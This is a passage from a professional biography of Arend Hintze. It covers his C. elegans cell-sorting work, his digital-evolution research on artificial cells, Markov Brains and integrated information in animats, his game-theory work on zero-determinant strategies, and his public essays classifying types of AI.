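# Arend Hintze: a professional biography

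## From worm embryos in Germany to artificial cells in California

Arend Hintze is a geneticist by training who works on digital evolution, in which programs or simulated organisms reproduce with mutations inside a computer and the better performers leave more copies. He trained in Germany and was a postdoctoral researcher with the physicist Christoph Adami at the Keck Graduate Institute in Claremont, California. He then moved to Michigan State University, first as a postdoc and later as an assistant professor of integrative biology and of computer science and engineering. He is now professor of microdata analysis at Dalarna University in Sweden, which uses the term for its discipline of collecting, processing and modelling detailed data to support decisions. When he arrived, the university described him as a doctor of genetics who had spent 14 years developing cognitive systems, mainly to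 control virtual robots.

Hintze's interest in artificial intelligence is older than his interest in biology. In a post he wrote as a postdoc at Michigan State for the blog of the university's BEACON Center (Center for the Study of Evolution in Action), he recalled having one of the first home computers as a child and immediately trying to program an AI on it. After years of trying, he concluded that no human could write such a program and that probably no human ever would. But evolution had produced intelligent beings without help or a plan. Somewhat disappointed in computer science, he went to university to study biology, which seemed to him the only science that dealt with evolution.

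That is a broad conclusion to draw from work on a home computer. Someone who fails to program an intelligence by hand can still try to train one on examples, an option Hintze considers in the post. He writes that neural networks are great at telling situations apart, but that somebody has to teach them from outside and each learns a single task. This was a fair description of most networks at the time. He later made the case on different grounds. The argument in *Arend Hintze*, his author page on the robotics news site Robohub from his years as an assistant professor, is that conventional software design will be limited by what people understand about the human brain. Rather than wait for neuroscience to catch up, his laboratory would use evolution, the one process that had already produced thinking beings. This version is easier to defend because it requires only that understanding the brain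 will take a long time, not that programming a mind is impossible.

### Sorting cells in a worm embryo

Hintze's doctorate, in genetics and developmental biology, dealt with how the egg of a nematode, a tiny roundworm, becomes a worm. His post names neither the university nor the supervisor, and the title and year of the thesis remain unclear. The best clue is a June 2006 paper on this subject, *Global cell sorting in the C. elegans embryo defines a new mechanism* (Schnabel, Bischoff and colleagues), which lists Hintze as the third of seven authors. Ralf Schnabel led a genetics group at the Technical University of Braunschweig, so he is the most likely supervisor, though co-authorship does not prove it.

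In *Evolution is at work in computers as well as life sciences*, Hintze (2018) recalls that in 2002 he was studying under a former student of one of that year's three winners of the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. He names neither the teacher nor the laureate. The winners, Sydney Brenner, Robert Horvitz and John Sulston, did their prizewinning work on the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, so Hintze was probably among worm researchers by then.

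*C. elegans* is a good animal for this kind of work because it is transparent, has few cells, and develops through almost the same sequence of cell divisions in every individual. Schnabel, in *Developmental Genetics*, describes his group's basic method as classical genetics: find mutations in the genes that control development, see what goes wrong, and work back to how cells acquire their fates. (A cell's fate is the type of tissue it and its descendants will form.)

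To see what goes wrong, the group filmed whole embryos. In *Studies of animal development using a 4D-microscopy system*, Hejnol and Schnabel describe the technique as three-dimensional time-lapse recording, with time as the fourth dimension. It captures cell divisions, migrations and deaths throughout development. For another paper from the group, *A Posterior Centre Establishes and Maintains Polarity of the Caenorhabditis elegans Embryo*, the system took a frame every 35 seconds. The researchers then followed the cells through the recording, saving each one's position about every two minutes, until they had the embryo's complete family tree and the path of every cell.

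In the recordings, Schnabel and colleagues found that cells travel long distances and sort themselves into coherent regions before the embryo begins to take on its shape. This contradicted the standard view. Biologists had assumed that division alone puts each cell in its place because the divisions are so regular.

Where a cell goes in the embryo could depend on its place of birth or on its fate. The two always coincide in a normal embryo, so the group separated them by experiment. A project description titled *Caenorhabditis elegans*, written soon after the worm's genome was completed, gives an example with two early cells called ABalp and ABarp (the letters record each cell's ancestry). When the researchers gave ABalp the fate of ABarp, its descendants started out in the wrong part of the embryo for their new fate, then migrated to the position where that fate belongs. According to Schnabel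 and colleagues, cells with altered fates would cross the entire embryo to get there, which shows that a cell's fate determines where it moves.

It was harder to establish how the cells find their way. At the time of the project description, the researchers had destroyed or removed various early cells to see whether the others would get lost. They concluded that no single guidepost cell directs the movement, and they doubted that contact between neighbours could be the whole explanation. Later work supported contact. *Musterbildung in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bischoff's doctoral thesis at the same institute, reports experiments showing that sorting depends only on local interactions between cells, without additional information such as a built-in sense of direction. Contact between neighbours can therefore produce a pattern that spans the embryo. TU Braunschweig's *Publications* lists a companion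 paper by Bischoff and Schnabel, from the same issue of *Developmental Biology*, with this result in its title.

Schnabel and colleagues called the mechanism "cell focusing" and reported that it also occurs in other animals. They observed that when cells with changed fates move to new positions, the shape of the body changes too.

### Evolution inside a computer

After finishing his doctorate, Hintze decided that researchers could study evolution sufficiently only in simulations, not in living things. In the post he also apologizes to "Rich", presumably Richard Lenski, the Michigan State biologist famous for a decades-long experiment with evolving bacteria. He does not explain his reasons there, but a simulation lets a researcher record every ancestor, rerun the same history under different conditions, and delete any gene to see what it was doing.

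The usual tool is a genetic algorithm, which scores candidate solutions, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Hintze explains it with AI systems that drive virtual cars. Suppose four of them drive a course with 20 obstacles. A driver's fitness, the score that determines how many offspring it leaves, is the number of obstacles it avoids. Under fitness-proportional selection, each driver's expected number of copies in the next generation is the population size times its own fitness, divided by the population's total fitness, which is 20 here.

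| Driver | Fitness | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 × 2/20 = 0.4 |
| B | 3 | 4 × 3/20 = 0.6 |
| C | 5 | 4 × 5/20 = 1.0 |
| D | 10 | 4 × 10/20 = 2.0 |

The actual number of copies depends on chance. In this example, B and C leave one copy each, D leaves two and A leaves none. Copying also introduces mutations. One copy of D gets worse and avoids only 5 obstacles, while the other happens to improve and avoids 11. The new scores are 3, 5, 5 and 11, and the average has risen from 5 to 6. In the next round, the improved driver can be expected to leave 1.83 copies and the damaged one 0.83, so the good mutation tends to spread and the bad one to disappear. No one has to know what makes a good driver for this to work, but someone has to choose the score, and the population will get better at whatever the score rewards, whether or not the researcher intended it.

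Hintze counts a process as evolution only if it has inheritance, variation and natural selection. Here, inheritance comes from copying, variation from mutations, and natural selection from unequal numbers of offspring.

Adami, with whom Hintze went to work, had come to the subject from physics. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Adami studied in Bonn, earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Stony Brook, New York, in 1991, and published on nuclear and particle physics before moving to Caltech in 1992. Two years later he published a paper on Avida, a system in which small self-copying programs mutate and compete inside a computer. He published a textbook, *Introduction to Artificial Life*, in 1998, and wrote a series of papers on digital organisms with Lenski and the computer scientist Charles Ofria, his former doctoral student. He also worked outside simulation, publishing three papers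 on the evolution of proteins in 2004 and 2005 with Frances Arnold, who later won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry. From 2004 to 2011 he was a professor at the Keck Graduate Institute.

It is uncertain exactly when Hintze joined Adami. The first paper with Hintze on Adami's list of publications appeared on 8 February 2008, and its experiments must have taken some time, so he had presumably arrived by 2007. The topic suited "Structure and Origin of Functional Modules", a US National Science Foundation grant on which Adami was a co-principal investigator from 2005 to 2010.

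### The artificial cell

In biology, a module is a group of genes that have many connections among themselves and a function separable from those of other groups. Modules should be useful in evolution, because a change to one leaves the rest of the organism alone. But it was unclear what makes them evolve. Earlier simulations, notably one by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon in 2005, suggested that a changing environment is the main cause. In *Evolution of Complex Modular Biological Networks* (2008), Hintze and Adami tested this idea on simulated cells that had to evolve a metabolism from almost nothing.

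They began by inventing a chemistry. It has three kinds of atom, named 1, 2 and 3 after the number of bonds each must have. Molecules are straight chains of at most twelve atoms. For example, 1-2-2-1 and 2=2 (the equals sign is a double bond) are valid molecules, but 1-3=1 is not, because its last atom would have two bonds instead of one. These rules allow 608 molecules. In a reaction, two molecules each break at one bond and swap pieces, so 1-2-1 and 1-2-2-1 can turn into 1-1 and 1-2-2-2-1. There are 5,020,279 valid reactions.

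The cells float in a flat, simulated tank. Sources in the tank supply the 53 smallest molecules, the precursors, which diffuse outwards, and a cell has to build the other 555 from them. Traces of the precursors leak into a cell unaided, but it needs transport proteins to take in more and enzymes to turn one molecule into another.

The cell's genome holds the instructions for both, written in the symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3 on two circular chromosomes. Four zeros in a row mark the start of a gene. The symbols after them set how much of the protein the cell makes, whether the protein imports, exports or catalyses, which molecule or reaction it works on, and how well it binds. A stretch of twelve symbols specifies the reaction. Hintze and Adami assigned the roughly 16.8 million possible stretches to the five million reactions so that every mutation there still yields a chemically valid reaction, though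 it may be useless to the cell.

Each run started from a genome with five genes. Two coded for enzymes with useful products, one for an enzyme with a useless product, one for an importer and one for an exporter. Only three were intentional. The sequence 0000 occurred by accident in two places inside the third gene, so the simulation read two more genes there, overlapping it. The extra proteins did nothing for the cell, and evolution removed them within a few dozen generations.

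A cell's fitness depends on how many different molecules it makes, how much of each it makes, and how complex they are. These contributions multiply, so a new pathway raises fitness by the same percentage however advanced the cell already is. The tank holds 1,000 cells. At every time step, one cell in sixteen dies, and fitter cells are more likely to replace the dead with their offspring. A copied genome carries one point mutation on average. It also has a one-in-sixteen chance of duplicating a stretch of 4 to 512 symbols, and the same chance of losing a stretch of that size. Duplication is important because it provides a spare copy of a gene that can mutate into something new while the original keeps working.

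Hintze and Adami ran this experiment in three environments. In the static environment, the sources of the precursors stayed in place. In the quasi-static one, one randomly chosen source moved at each time step. In the dynamic one, all the sources moved at every step, and a random quarter of the precursors was missing, with the missing set changing from time to time. The researchers had switched off the cells' movement and fixed them at the centre of the tank, so the cells could not follow the sources.

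Over as many as 5,000 generations, the five genes grew into large metabolisms. One cell from a dynamic environment had 534 genes and made 435 molecules. Its network, with each protein and molecule as a node, had 969 nodes and 1,698 connections. Usually, existing genes duplicated and diverged, and the resulting pathways joined up later. The evolved networks resembled those of real organisms in some respects. Most nodes had few connections and a few hubs had very many, much as in the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*, and the path between any two nodes stayed short even as the networks grew.

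The experiment was meant to compare modularity in the static and dynamic environments. Hintze and Adami scored modularity with a method that merges a network's nodes step by step and measures how much information about its structure survives. A random network scores 0.5, and a higher score indicates modules. They averaged nine runs in each environment. Modularity rose over the long run in both, but for most of the time it was significantly lower in the dynamic environment, the opposite of what Kashtan and Alon's work would suggest.

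Hintze and Adami attribute the result to the unreliable supply of precursors. A cell that cannot count on finding a precursor does better if it can make that precursor itself, preferably in several ways from different ingredients. Cells in the dynamic environment evolved many such reactions, which connected pathways that would otherwise have stayed separate and so made the network less modular. In the static environment the pathways could remain separate. The extra connections also helped protect cells against the loss of precursors. As evolution went on, cells in the static and quasi-static environments became more vulnerable to such losses, while those in the dynamic environment hardly did. The more robust cells therefore had less modular networks, although biologists often expect robustness and modularity to occur together.

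Kashtan and Alon had evolved logic circuits in an environment that changed in a modular way, rewarding first one function and then another. A circuit built from separable parts can adapt to such changes by rewiring one part. Random shortages have no such structure for a network to match. Hintze and Adami attribute the opposite outcomes to this difference and to the difference between circuits and metabolisms. Their explanation is plausible, but their experiment does not test it, since none of the three environments changed in a modular way. The experiment also does not show which of the two differences matters more. The study's firmer result is that modules can evolve in an environment that does not change.

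The simulation also allowed tests that were laborious in a living cell. In the network with 969 nodes, Hintze and Adami found 44 pairs of genes where the cell could lose either one without harm but suffered if it lost both. They also looked at 7,290 pairs where cutting one gene's activity to a tenth did damage that doubling the other's activity at least partly repaired. They then removed the nodes that carry the most traffic between other nodes, which are likely to be bridges between modules, and tracked which pairs became disconnected. The repairing pairs separated early, sooner than pairs picked at random, while the backup pairs mostly stayed connected. So a gene's backup tends to be in the same module, and a gene that can repair the damage tends to be in a different one.

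A network of 1,038 yeast proteins partly matched these results. Backups again stayed connected for longer than repairing pairs, but both kinds outlasted the random pairs. Hintze and Adami attribute the discrepancy to differences in the type of network and in how yeast biologists identify repairing pairs. They may well be right, but the yeast data still support their conclusion about backups better than their conclusion about repair.

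In his BEACON post, Hintze says his main contributions from this period include a way to translate a genome into a complex network and methods for analysing the resulting networks. The same idea can be applied to networks other than metabolisms, and at Michigan State he used it for Markov Brains, evolvable artificial brains whose genomes encode small logic gates instead of enzymes.

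## Michigan State University: evolved brains, cooperation games and a faculty post

According to his curriculum vitae, Adami was a visiting professor of microbiology and molecular genetics at Michigan State in 2010 and 2011, then became professor of that subject and of physics and astronomy in August 2011. Hintze came to Michigan State as a postdoc, probably at about the same time.

The university was then setting up the BEACON Center, where biologists, computer scientists and engineers would study evolution together. On 17 February 2010, officials announced a $25 million grant for it from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), with funding to start on 1 June (The State News, *MSU awarded $25M grant to establish new science center*, 2010). The center was one of five Science and Technology Centers that NSF had recently established (University of Texas at Austin, 2010). Michigan State led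 the consortium. Its partners were North Carolina A&T State University and the universities of Idaho, Texas at Austin and Washington (NSF, *Bio/computational Evolution in Action CONsortium (BEACON)*).

Ben Kerr, the biologist who managed Washington's share of the project, explains in the University of Washington's *UW scientists will continue studies of evolution in real time* that the members wanted to understand evolution in living things and to use it to improve software and solve engineering problems. The foundation later renewed the grant with $22.5 million for a final five years.

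Hintze, a geneticist who evolved computer programs, suited both aims. Some of his postdoctoral work was more routine. He writes that he and Titus Brown, a professor at the university, were developing a web portal where biologists could rent cloud computers to analyse genetic sequences.

### How a Markov Brain works

Most of Hintze's research at Michigan State used Markov Brains. Hintze, Edlund and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Brains*, describe the technology in full. A Markov Brain consists of a row of nodes, which in the early versions are either on (1) or off (0), and a set of logic gates that update them. Tehrani-Saleh, LaBar and Adami (2018), in *Evolution leads to a diversity of motion-detection neuronal circuits*, distinguish three types of node. Sensor nodes receive information from the environment, motor nodes control what the animat does, and hidden nodes do the processing in between.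 (An animat is a simulated animal or robot with an artificial brain.)

At each step, the environment sets the sensor nodes. All the gates then update at once, each reading its input nodes, looking up the result in its own table and writing it to its output nodes. The simulation reads the motor nodes and moves the animat accordingly. A gate that reads a hidden node and writes back to it can preserve the node's value from step to step, which gives the brain a memory.

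Take a gate with two inputs, a sensor node and a hidden node, and one output, a motor node. The inputs have four possible combinations, so the table has four rows. The output is either 0 or 1, so each row needs two probabilities. In general, a gate with n inputs and m outputs needs 2ⁿ × 2ᵐ of them. The genome supplies a number for each, and the program divides that number by the total for its row, so that every row adds up to 1. With invented numbers, the table might look like this:

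| Sensor | Hidden node | Numbers in the genome | Chance that the motor is off | Chance that the motor is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200, 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 90, 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 50, 150 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 120, 120 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the sensor is on and the hidden node is off, the third row applies, and the motor switches on with probability 150/200, or 0.75. A mutation that changes the 50 to 150 would lower this to 0.5. If every row contained only a 0 and a 1, the gate would be deterministic. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

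The genome also determines the wiring. It is a list of up to 20,000 numbers, most of which usually do nothing. The number 42 followed by 213 marks the start of a probabilistic gate, much as four zeros marked the start of a gene in the artificial cell. The 42 is a tribute to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The numbers that follow set, in order, how many inputs and outputs the gate has, which nodes they connect to, and what its table contains. When a genome reproduces, single numbers can change, and there is typically a 20% chance that a stretch of 256 to 512 numbers is duplicated and a 20% chance that such a stretch is deleted. A probabilistic gate takes up about 300 numbers, so a single duplication can copy a whole gate.

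In a conventional neural network, every node in one layer usually connects to every node in the next, and all of them do the same kind of calculation. The gates of a Markov Brain differ from one another and have few connections. Hintze and colleagues write that, in their experience, this makes Markov Brains better at fine-grained behaviour and at combining information over time, but they report no head-to-head comparison. The drawback is that Markov Brains evolve slowly. A population of 100 typically needs thousands of generations to settle on a solution.

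The sparse wiring also makes it easier to find out how an evolved brain works. Researchers can delete a gate, or hold a node at 0, and see what the animat can no longer do. Hintze had learned this method of classical genetics by working on worms.

In his BEACON post, Hintze calls the system he was helping to develop NEUERA and describes it as many small probabilistic logic gates that can evolve. This description matches a Markov Brain, so NEUERA was probably an early name for the technology or for one version of the software. Hintze and colleagues credit Jeffrey Edlund of Caltech with the first version, and Hintze with a later framework that combined deterministic and probabilistic gates.

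The post also claims that such brains can solve any computational task. The more careful technical introduction says that a network of deterministic gates could in principle reproduce an old computer processor and so simulate a universal computer, but that evolution is extremely unlikely ever to produce such a network. The system changed Hintze's job from designing an AI to building worlds in which intelligent behaviour might evolve.

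### Animats in a maze

Two of the best-known studies with these brains came from a collaboration with the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch. Tononi had proposed integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with integrated information, written Φ (phi). Φ is the information that a network as a whole carries from one moment to the next beyond what its parts carry separately. Markov Brains are small enough for researchers to calculate Φ exactly, and researchers can check whether it increases as the brains evolve better behaviour.

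Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, calculate Φ as follows, with H standing for the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the present state for someone who knows the next one:

Φ = (sum of H for each part on its own) − (H for the whole network)

Suppose a network has two nodes, each on half the time and independent of the other, and they swap values at every step. Knowing the next state of both nodes is enough to work out their present state exactly, so H for the whole is 0. Knowing only one node's next state reveals nothing about that node's present state, so H is 1 bit for each part, and Φ is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits. If each node kept its own value instead, H would be 0 for the whole and for each part, so Φ would also be 0.

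In a larger network, Φ depends on how one divides the network. The researchers try every possible division and use the one in which the parts depend on each other least, after adjusting for their size. Ten nodes allow 115,975 divisions. The 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* allow about 4.8 × 10⁴⁵⁷, too many for an exact calculation. A single disconnected node would reduce Φ for the whole network to 0, so Edlund and colleagues report the value for the group of nodes where it is highest.

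Their animats had twelve nodes: six sensors, four hidden nodes and two motors. The animats had to get through a series of walls, each with one door in a random place. A signal in each doorway indicated whether the next door was to the right, but it vanished as soon as the animat moved on, so the animat had to remember it to use it. The researchers ran the experiment 64 times, each time evolving 300 random genomes over 50,000 generations, and changed the maze every 100 generations so that the animats could not adapt to one layout.

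The best animat reached 88% of the maximum score. A controller the researchers wrote by hand reached only 93%, because they had forced all the gates to be slightly random. Around generation 15,000, the animat's ancestors began to store the door signal in one hidden node. By the end, its brain had 17 gates, but only nine did anything useful.

Edlund and colleagues then compared the final animats of the 64 runs. The rank correlation between Φ and fitness was 0.937, where 1 would mean that ranking the runs by either would give the same order. The correlation with fitness was 0.63 for predictive information, an older measure based only on how well the sensors predict the motors, and 0.335 for the total information that the network processed.

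However, the runs fell into two groups. Animats that could not use the door signal stayed below about 60% of the maximum score, while nearly all of those that could exceeded 70%. Some of the correlation therefore reflects whether the animats had evolved one bit of memory. That difference cannot explain all of it, because two equal-sized groups with no correlation within them would produce a rank correlation of only about 0.75.

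### Catching and avoiding blocks

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) tested whether the demands of the environment affect integration, which a single maze could not show. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, they compared four versions of a game similar to Tetris. Blocks drift sideways as they fall, and the animat has to catch some sizes and avoid others. It is three units wide, with a sensor at each end and a blind spot in the middle, and its brain has only four hidden nodes. It has to combine what it senses at different times to tell which way a block is moving.

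The researchers ran each task 50 times, with 100 animats and 60,000 generations per run. Fitness was the share of 128 blocks that an animat handled correctly.

| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final fitness | Runs with a perfect final score | Average correlation of Φ with fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 13 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 22 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 0 | 0.27 |
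| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 0 | 0.50 |

The first task needs the least memory, because only the larger block can trigger both sensors at once, and the fourth needs the most. The correlations between fitness and Φ rise in the same order, but they are not comparable with the 0.937 from the maze. They are calculated over time within each line of descent instead of across the final animats of different runs, and they use a newer definition of Φ, based on cause and effect.

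In the first task, 7 of the 13 perfect brains had no integration, and in the second, 6 of 22 had none. In the fourth, all eight lines that ended above 90% had integrated brains. When Albantakis and colleagues disabled one of the two sensors in the first task, so that the animats had to rely more on memory, more integration evolved there too.

Albantakis and colleagues argue that integrated brains have an advantage because they can fit more functions into the same number of nodes. They point out that a brain with a Φ of 0 could in principle solve any of the tasks, given enough nodes and time. So the advantage of integration depends on the limit of four hidden nodes as well as the difficulty of the game.

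Both studies show that Φ tends to increase when small networks evolve to do certain tasks. Neither shows that an animat is conscious or that consciousness helps an animal survive. Those conclusions would require integrated information theory to be right, which the experiments do not test. Albantakis and colleagues make their remarks on the evolution of consciousness conditional on the theory. Edlund and colleagues write that the usefulness of Φ as a measure of brain complexity, "let alone consciousness", depends on tests with more complex networks.

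*Consciousness*, a 2015 paper by Tononi and Koch, goes further and uses the animat studies to explain why consciousness evolved. This is a reasonable use of the results for readers who already accept the theory, but it gives others no reason to accept it. The seven brains that performed perfectly without integration are also hard to reconcile with any simple link between Φ and successful behaviour.

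### Why extortion does not pay

Hintze was also working on evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies spread when players reproduce according to their payoffs. In his BEACON post, he recalls a "very disappointing month" reading 30 years of the field's literature. He thought the evolutionary part was wrong in most of it. In his own work, he wrote a player's strategy as a set of probabilities, stored these as genes and let them evolve.

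The standard game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. In the repeated game, a simple strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson surprised the field with "zero-determinant" strategies. A player can choose the four probabilities so that they fix a relation between the two long-run scores, whatever the other player does. An extortioner, for example, can keep its own gain above 1 point at χ (chi) times the opponent's. The opponent can earn more by cooperating more, but the extortioner then gains even more. Press and Dyson concluded that such a player would always dominate an opponent that evolves to maximise its own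 score.

Adami and Hintze disagreed in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012). They argued that a successful strategy in a population soon has to play against copies of itself. They published the final version in *Nature Communications* in 2013.

With these payoffs, the best that an opponent can earn against an extortioner is (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ) points per round, while the extortioner gets (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ). If χ is 3, the opponent earns 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. But when two extortioners with scores x and y meet, both try to impose the same rule:

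x − 1 = χ(y − 1) and y − 1 = χ(x − 1)

Substituting one into the other gives x − 1 = χ²(x − 1). If χ is greater than 1, x must be 1, and so must y. Extortioners never cooperate after a round in which both players defected, so once two of them defect together, they keep defecting. In a population of extortioners, everyone earns 1 point per round. A cooperative newcomer earns 1.91, so it leaves more offspring even though it never outscores an opponent.

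Other zero-determinant strategies fix the opponent's score. Adami and Hintze studied one that holds every opponent to 2 points, and matched it against Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one.

| | Against the score-fixer | Against Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
| The score-fixer earns | 2 | 2.45 |
| Pavlov earns | 2 | 3 |

The score-fixer beats Pavlov in every match, by 2.45 to 2. But Pavlov does as well against the score-fixer as the score-fixer does against itself, and does better against other Pavlov players than the score-fixer does. Pavlov therefore takes over whatever the starting proportions. Simulations with 1,024 players gave much the same result as the equations.

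Adami and Hintze also started populations made up entirely of the score-fixing zero-determinant strategy and let its probabilities mutate. The strategy evolved into a generous cooperator, even though the original strategy beats that cooperator when there are no mutations. Most mutants lack the exact probabilities that a zero-determinant strategy needs, and these mutants undermine it.

There is an exception for players who can recognise their own kind. Suppose score-fixers carry a tag, cooperate with each other for 3 points, and hold everyone else to 2. Against players who always defect, they earn 0.75, while the defectors earn 1 from each other. If x is the score-fixers' share of the population, they do better when

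3x + 0.75(1 − x) > 2x + 1(1 − x)

which means when x is above 20%. If their opponents also learn to recognise and cooperate with their own kind, the last term becomes 3(1 − x), and the threshold rises to 69%. Opponents could also copy the tag. Adami and Hintze therefore expect any such advantage to be short-lived. The exception agrees with the lesson Hintze drew from this research in his post, that players with information about each other can evolve strategies that are better in the long run.

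Adami and Hintze's case against extortion has held up better than their title's broader claim about zero-determinant strategies. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, agree that extortioners fail in populations. But they find that "generous" zero-determinant strategies, which forgive defectors, resist replacement by other strategies in all but the smallest populations. Adami and Hintze had examined only part of the zero-determinant family and did not expect the rest to change their overall result. The generous strategies did change it, but they also support the pair's main argument because they succeed by doing well against each other.

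### Collaborators and the faculty post

Adami was by far Hintze's most frequent co-author. The curriculum vitae lists about 30 joint works by 2020. In one of them, from 2011, the two returned to *C. elegans* with Jifeng Qian and looked for recurring patterns in the wiring of its nervous system.

Two of Adami's doctoral students in computer science also collaborated regularly with Hintze. Jory Schossau, who graduated in 2017, worked with Hintze and Adami on altruism in microbes and on a 2016 review of how to simulate evolutionary games with individual players. The three also reported that measures of what happens inside a brain can help Markov Brains evolve to solve complex tasks. Randal Olson, who graduated in 2015, extended Hintze's software to handle swarms, predators and prey. In a 2013 paper, he, Hintze, Adami and two colleagues found that swarming can evolve simply because groups confuse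 predators.

One of those colleagues was Fred Dyer, who studies animal behaviour at Michigan State. He also worked with Hintze on how animats navigate when they are unsure of their position. Hintze and colleagues thank him, among others, for "attempting to keep us honest" about real brains and animals.

One weakness of this line of research was that results from Markov Brains might not hold for other kinds of artificial brain. In 2017, Clifford Bohm, Hintze and Nitash C G addressed this with MABE (Modular Agent Based Evolver), a software platform that lets researchers swap one kind of artificial brain for another and rerun the same experiment.

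By then Hintze had joined the faculty, probably becoming an assistant professor between December 2014 and September 2017. In June 2013 his affiliations were BEACON and the Department of Microbiology and Molecular Genetics, where Adami was a professor. The block-catching study of December 2014 lists neither of the departments he later joined, Integrative Biology and Computer Science and Engineering, but the technical introduction of September 2017 lists both. The Next Web, a technology news site, calls him an assistant professor in both subjects on its author page, *All Articles By Arend Hintze*.

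## Writing about AI for the public, 2016 to 2018

Hintze had tried to explain his work to outsiders well before he joined the faculty. In his BEACON post, he describes people nodding, saying "In the computer, I see!" and changing the subject, and admits that the work "remains hard to communicate". The BEACON Center lists a second post from his postdoc years, about a visit to the psychologist Ralph Hertwig at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. In February 2016, Kevin Lavery interviewed Hintze on local public radio about the future of AI for *Beyond Deep Blue*, 20 years to the day after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue first won a game against Garry Kasparov.

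He reached far more readers through The Conversation, a nonprofit news site where academics write articles with editors' help. Other outlets can republish them for free. The University of Illinois Chicago's staff guide, *The Conversation*, puts the number of these outlets at over 1,000 online and more than 300 in print.

Neither Hintze nor an editor seems to have said publicly why he began writing these essays. Michigan State wanted its researchers to write, and it joined The Conversation as a founding member in December 2015, eleven months before his first essay. *MSU Has Paid Nearly $400K to a Left-Wing News Outlet Since 2016* (Dickson, 2025), a hostile article about the cost, quotes a university payment form from March 2016. The official who filled it in expected membership to help place stories in outlets such as *Time* and to assist in "elevating MSU's reputation". Membership gave Hintze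 the opportunity, but the best clue to his own motive is his first essay, which answers a government report that he thought had slighted his field.

### Four types of AI

In 2016 the White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, one of two reports on AI it published that day. *The White House Sizes Up The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, in Popular Science, describes it as a survey of the field and of the policy questions ahead. Hintze approved of the government's doubts that machines would match general human intelligence within 20 years, but he complained that the report was almost entirely about "the boring kind of AI", meaning machine learning and deep learning, and gave evolutionary research only a dismissive half-sentence. He replied in *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016), which was out by 14 November,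 when Live Science ran it under a different title.

Hintze classifies machines by what they can keep track of. A reactive machine, his Type I, has no memory and always responds the same way to the same situation. His main example is Deep Blue, which considered only the current position on the board, apart from a rule about repeated moves. A machine with limited memory, Type II, also uses recent observations. A self-driving car has to observe another car over time to work out its speed and direction, but in Hintze's account it does not keep these observations to learn from them later. Type III would have what psychologists call a theory of mind, an understanding that others have thoughts and feelings that affect what they do. Type IV would be self-aware, with representations of itself as well as of others. In 2016 he regarded Types III and IV as machines of the future.

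The boundary between Types I and II is blurry because a machine can use the past either by remembering recent events or by having learned from examples long before. Hintze discusses AlphaGo, Google's Go program, under Type I, but its neural network had learned from earlier games, so past experience did inform its moves. Coursera's *4 Types of AI*, which in 2026 still credits Hintze with the scheme, has the same problem. It lists Netflix's recommendations under machines without memory, although they depend on everything a customer has watched.

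Hintze's own research concerns Type II machines. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued for building only reactive machines, because people are bad at programming accurate models of the world. Hintze agrees that this is difficult but concludes that machines should evolve their own models. His maze animats support this on a small scale, because their ancestors evolved a way to store the door signal without being programmed to. By his definitions, storing that single bit probably makes them Type II machines.

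Hintze has no comparable experiments to support Types III and IV, and the order of the two is open to question. He presents self-awareness as an extension of theory of mind. But in his example, we assume a driver who honks at us is angry because that is how we feel when we honk, so self-knowledge comes first and makes it possible to understand others. He also equates consciousness with self-awareness, although under integrated information theory, which he had helped apply to animats, a network could be conscious without representing itself.

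The essay still spread. The World Economic Forum republished it, and the news site Inverse called it *The 4 Types of AI That Will Rule Our Future*. It also led to an interview on statewide radio, Michigan Public's *MSU researcher looks to biological evolution for clues to improve artificial intelligence* (2017). Interlochen Public Radio, which shared the interview, reports that Hintze considered HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to be probably a Type I machine or a poorly designed Type II. This classification is surprising because HAL deceives its crew, and it suggests that the types are hard to apply.

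Similar categories later appeared in specialist literature. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) introduces them with a warning about oversimplification and speculates that a machine with a theory of mind would be invaluable in resolving a financial crisis. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Smart Healthcare* classifies most of today's medical AI as limited memory.

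### What Hintze fears

The second essay, *What an Artificial Intelligence Researcher Fears about AI*, came out in July 2017. Scientific American, Live Science and the Alva Review-Courier, a local Oklahoma newspaper, published it on 14 July, and CBS News also carried it. Hintze describes four fears, some much more closely related to his research than others.

Hintze begins with unforeseen failures. He writes that the engineers behind the *Titanic*, the space shuttle and the Chernobyl reactor may have understood each component but not how the components worked together, and that small faults combined into disasters. He thinks AI researchers could make the same mistake by adding one algorithm after another to systems whose intelligence they do not understand. In 2017 the stakes were low, since a faulty AI might lose a quiz show or a game of Go, but he expected people to give machines more responsibility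 as the machines became more skilled.

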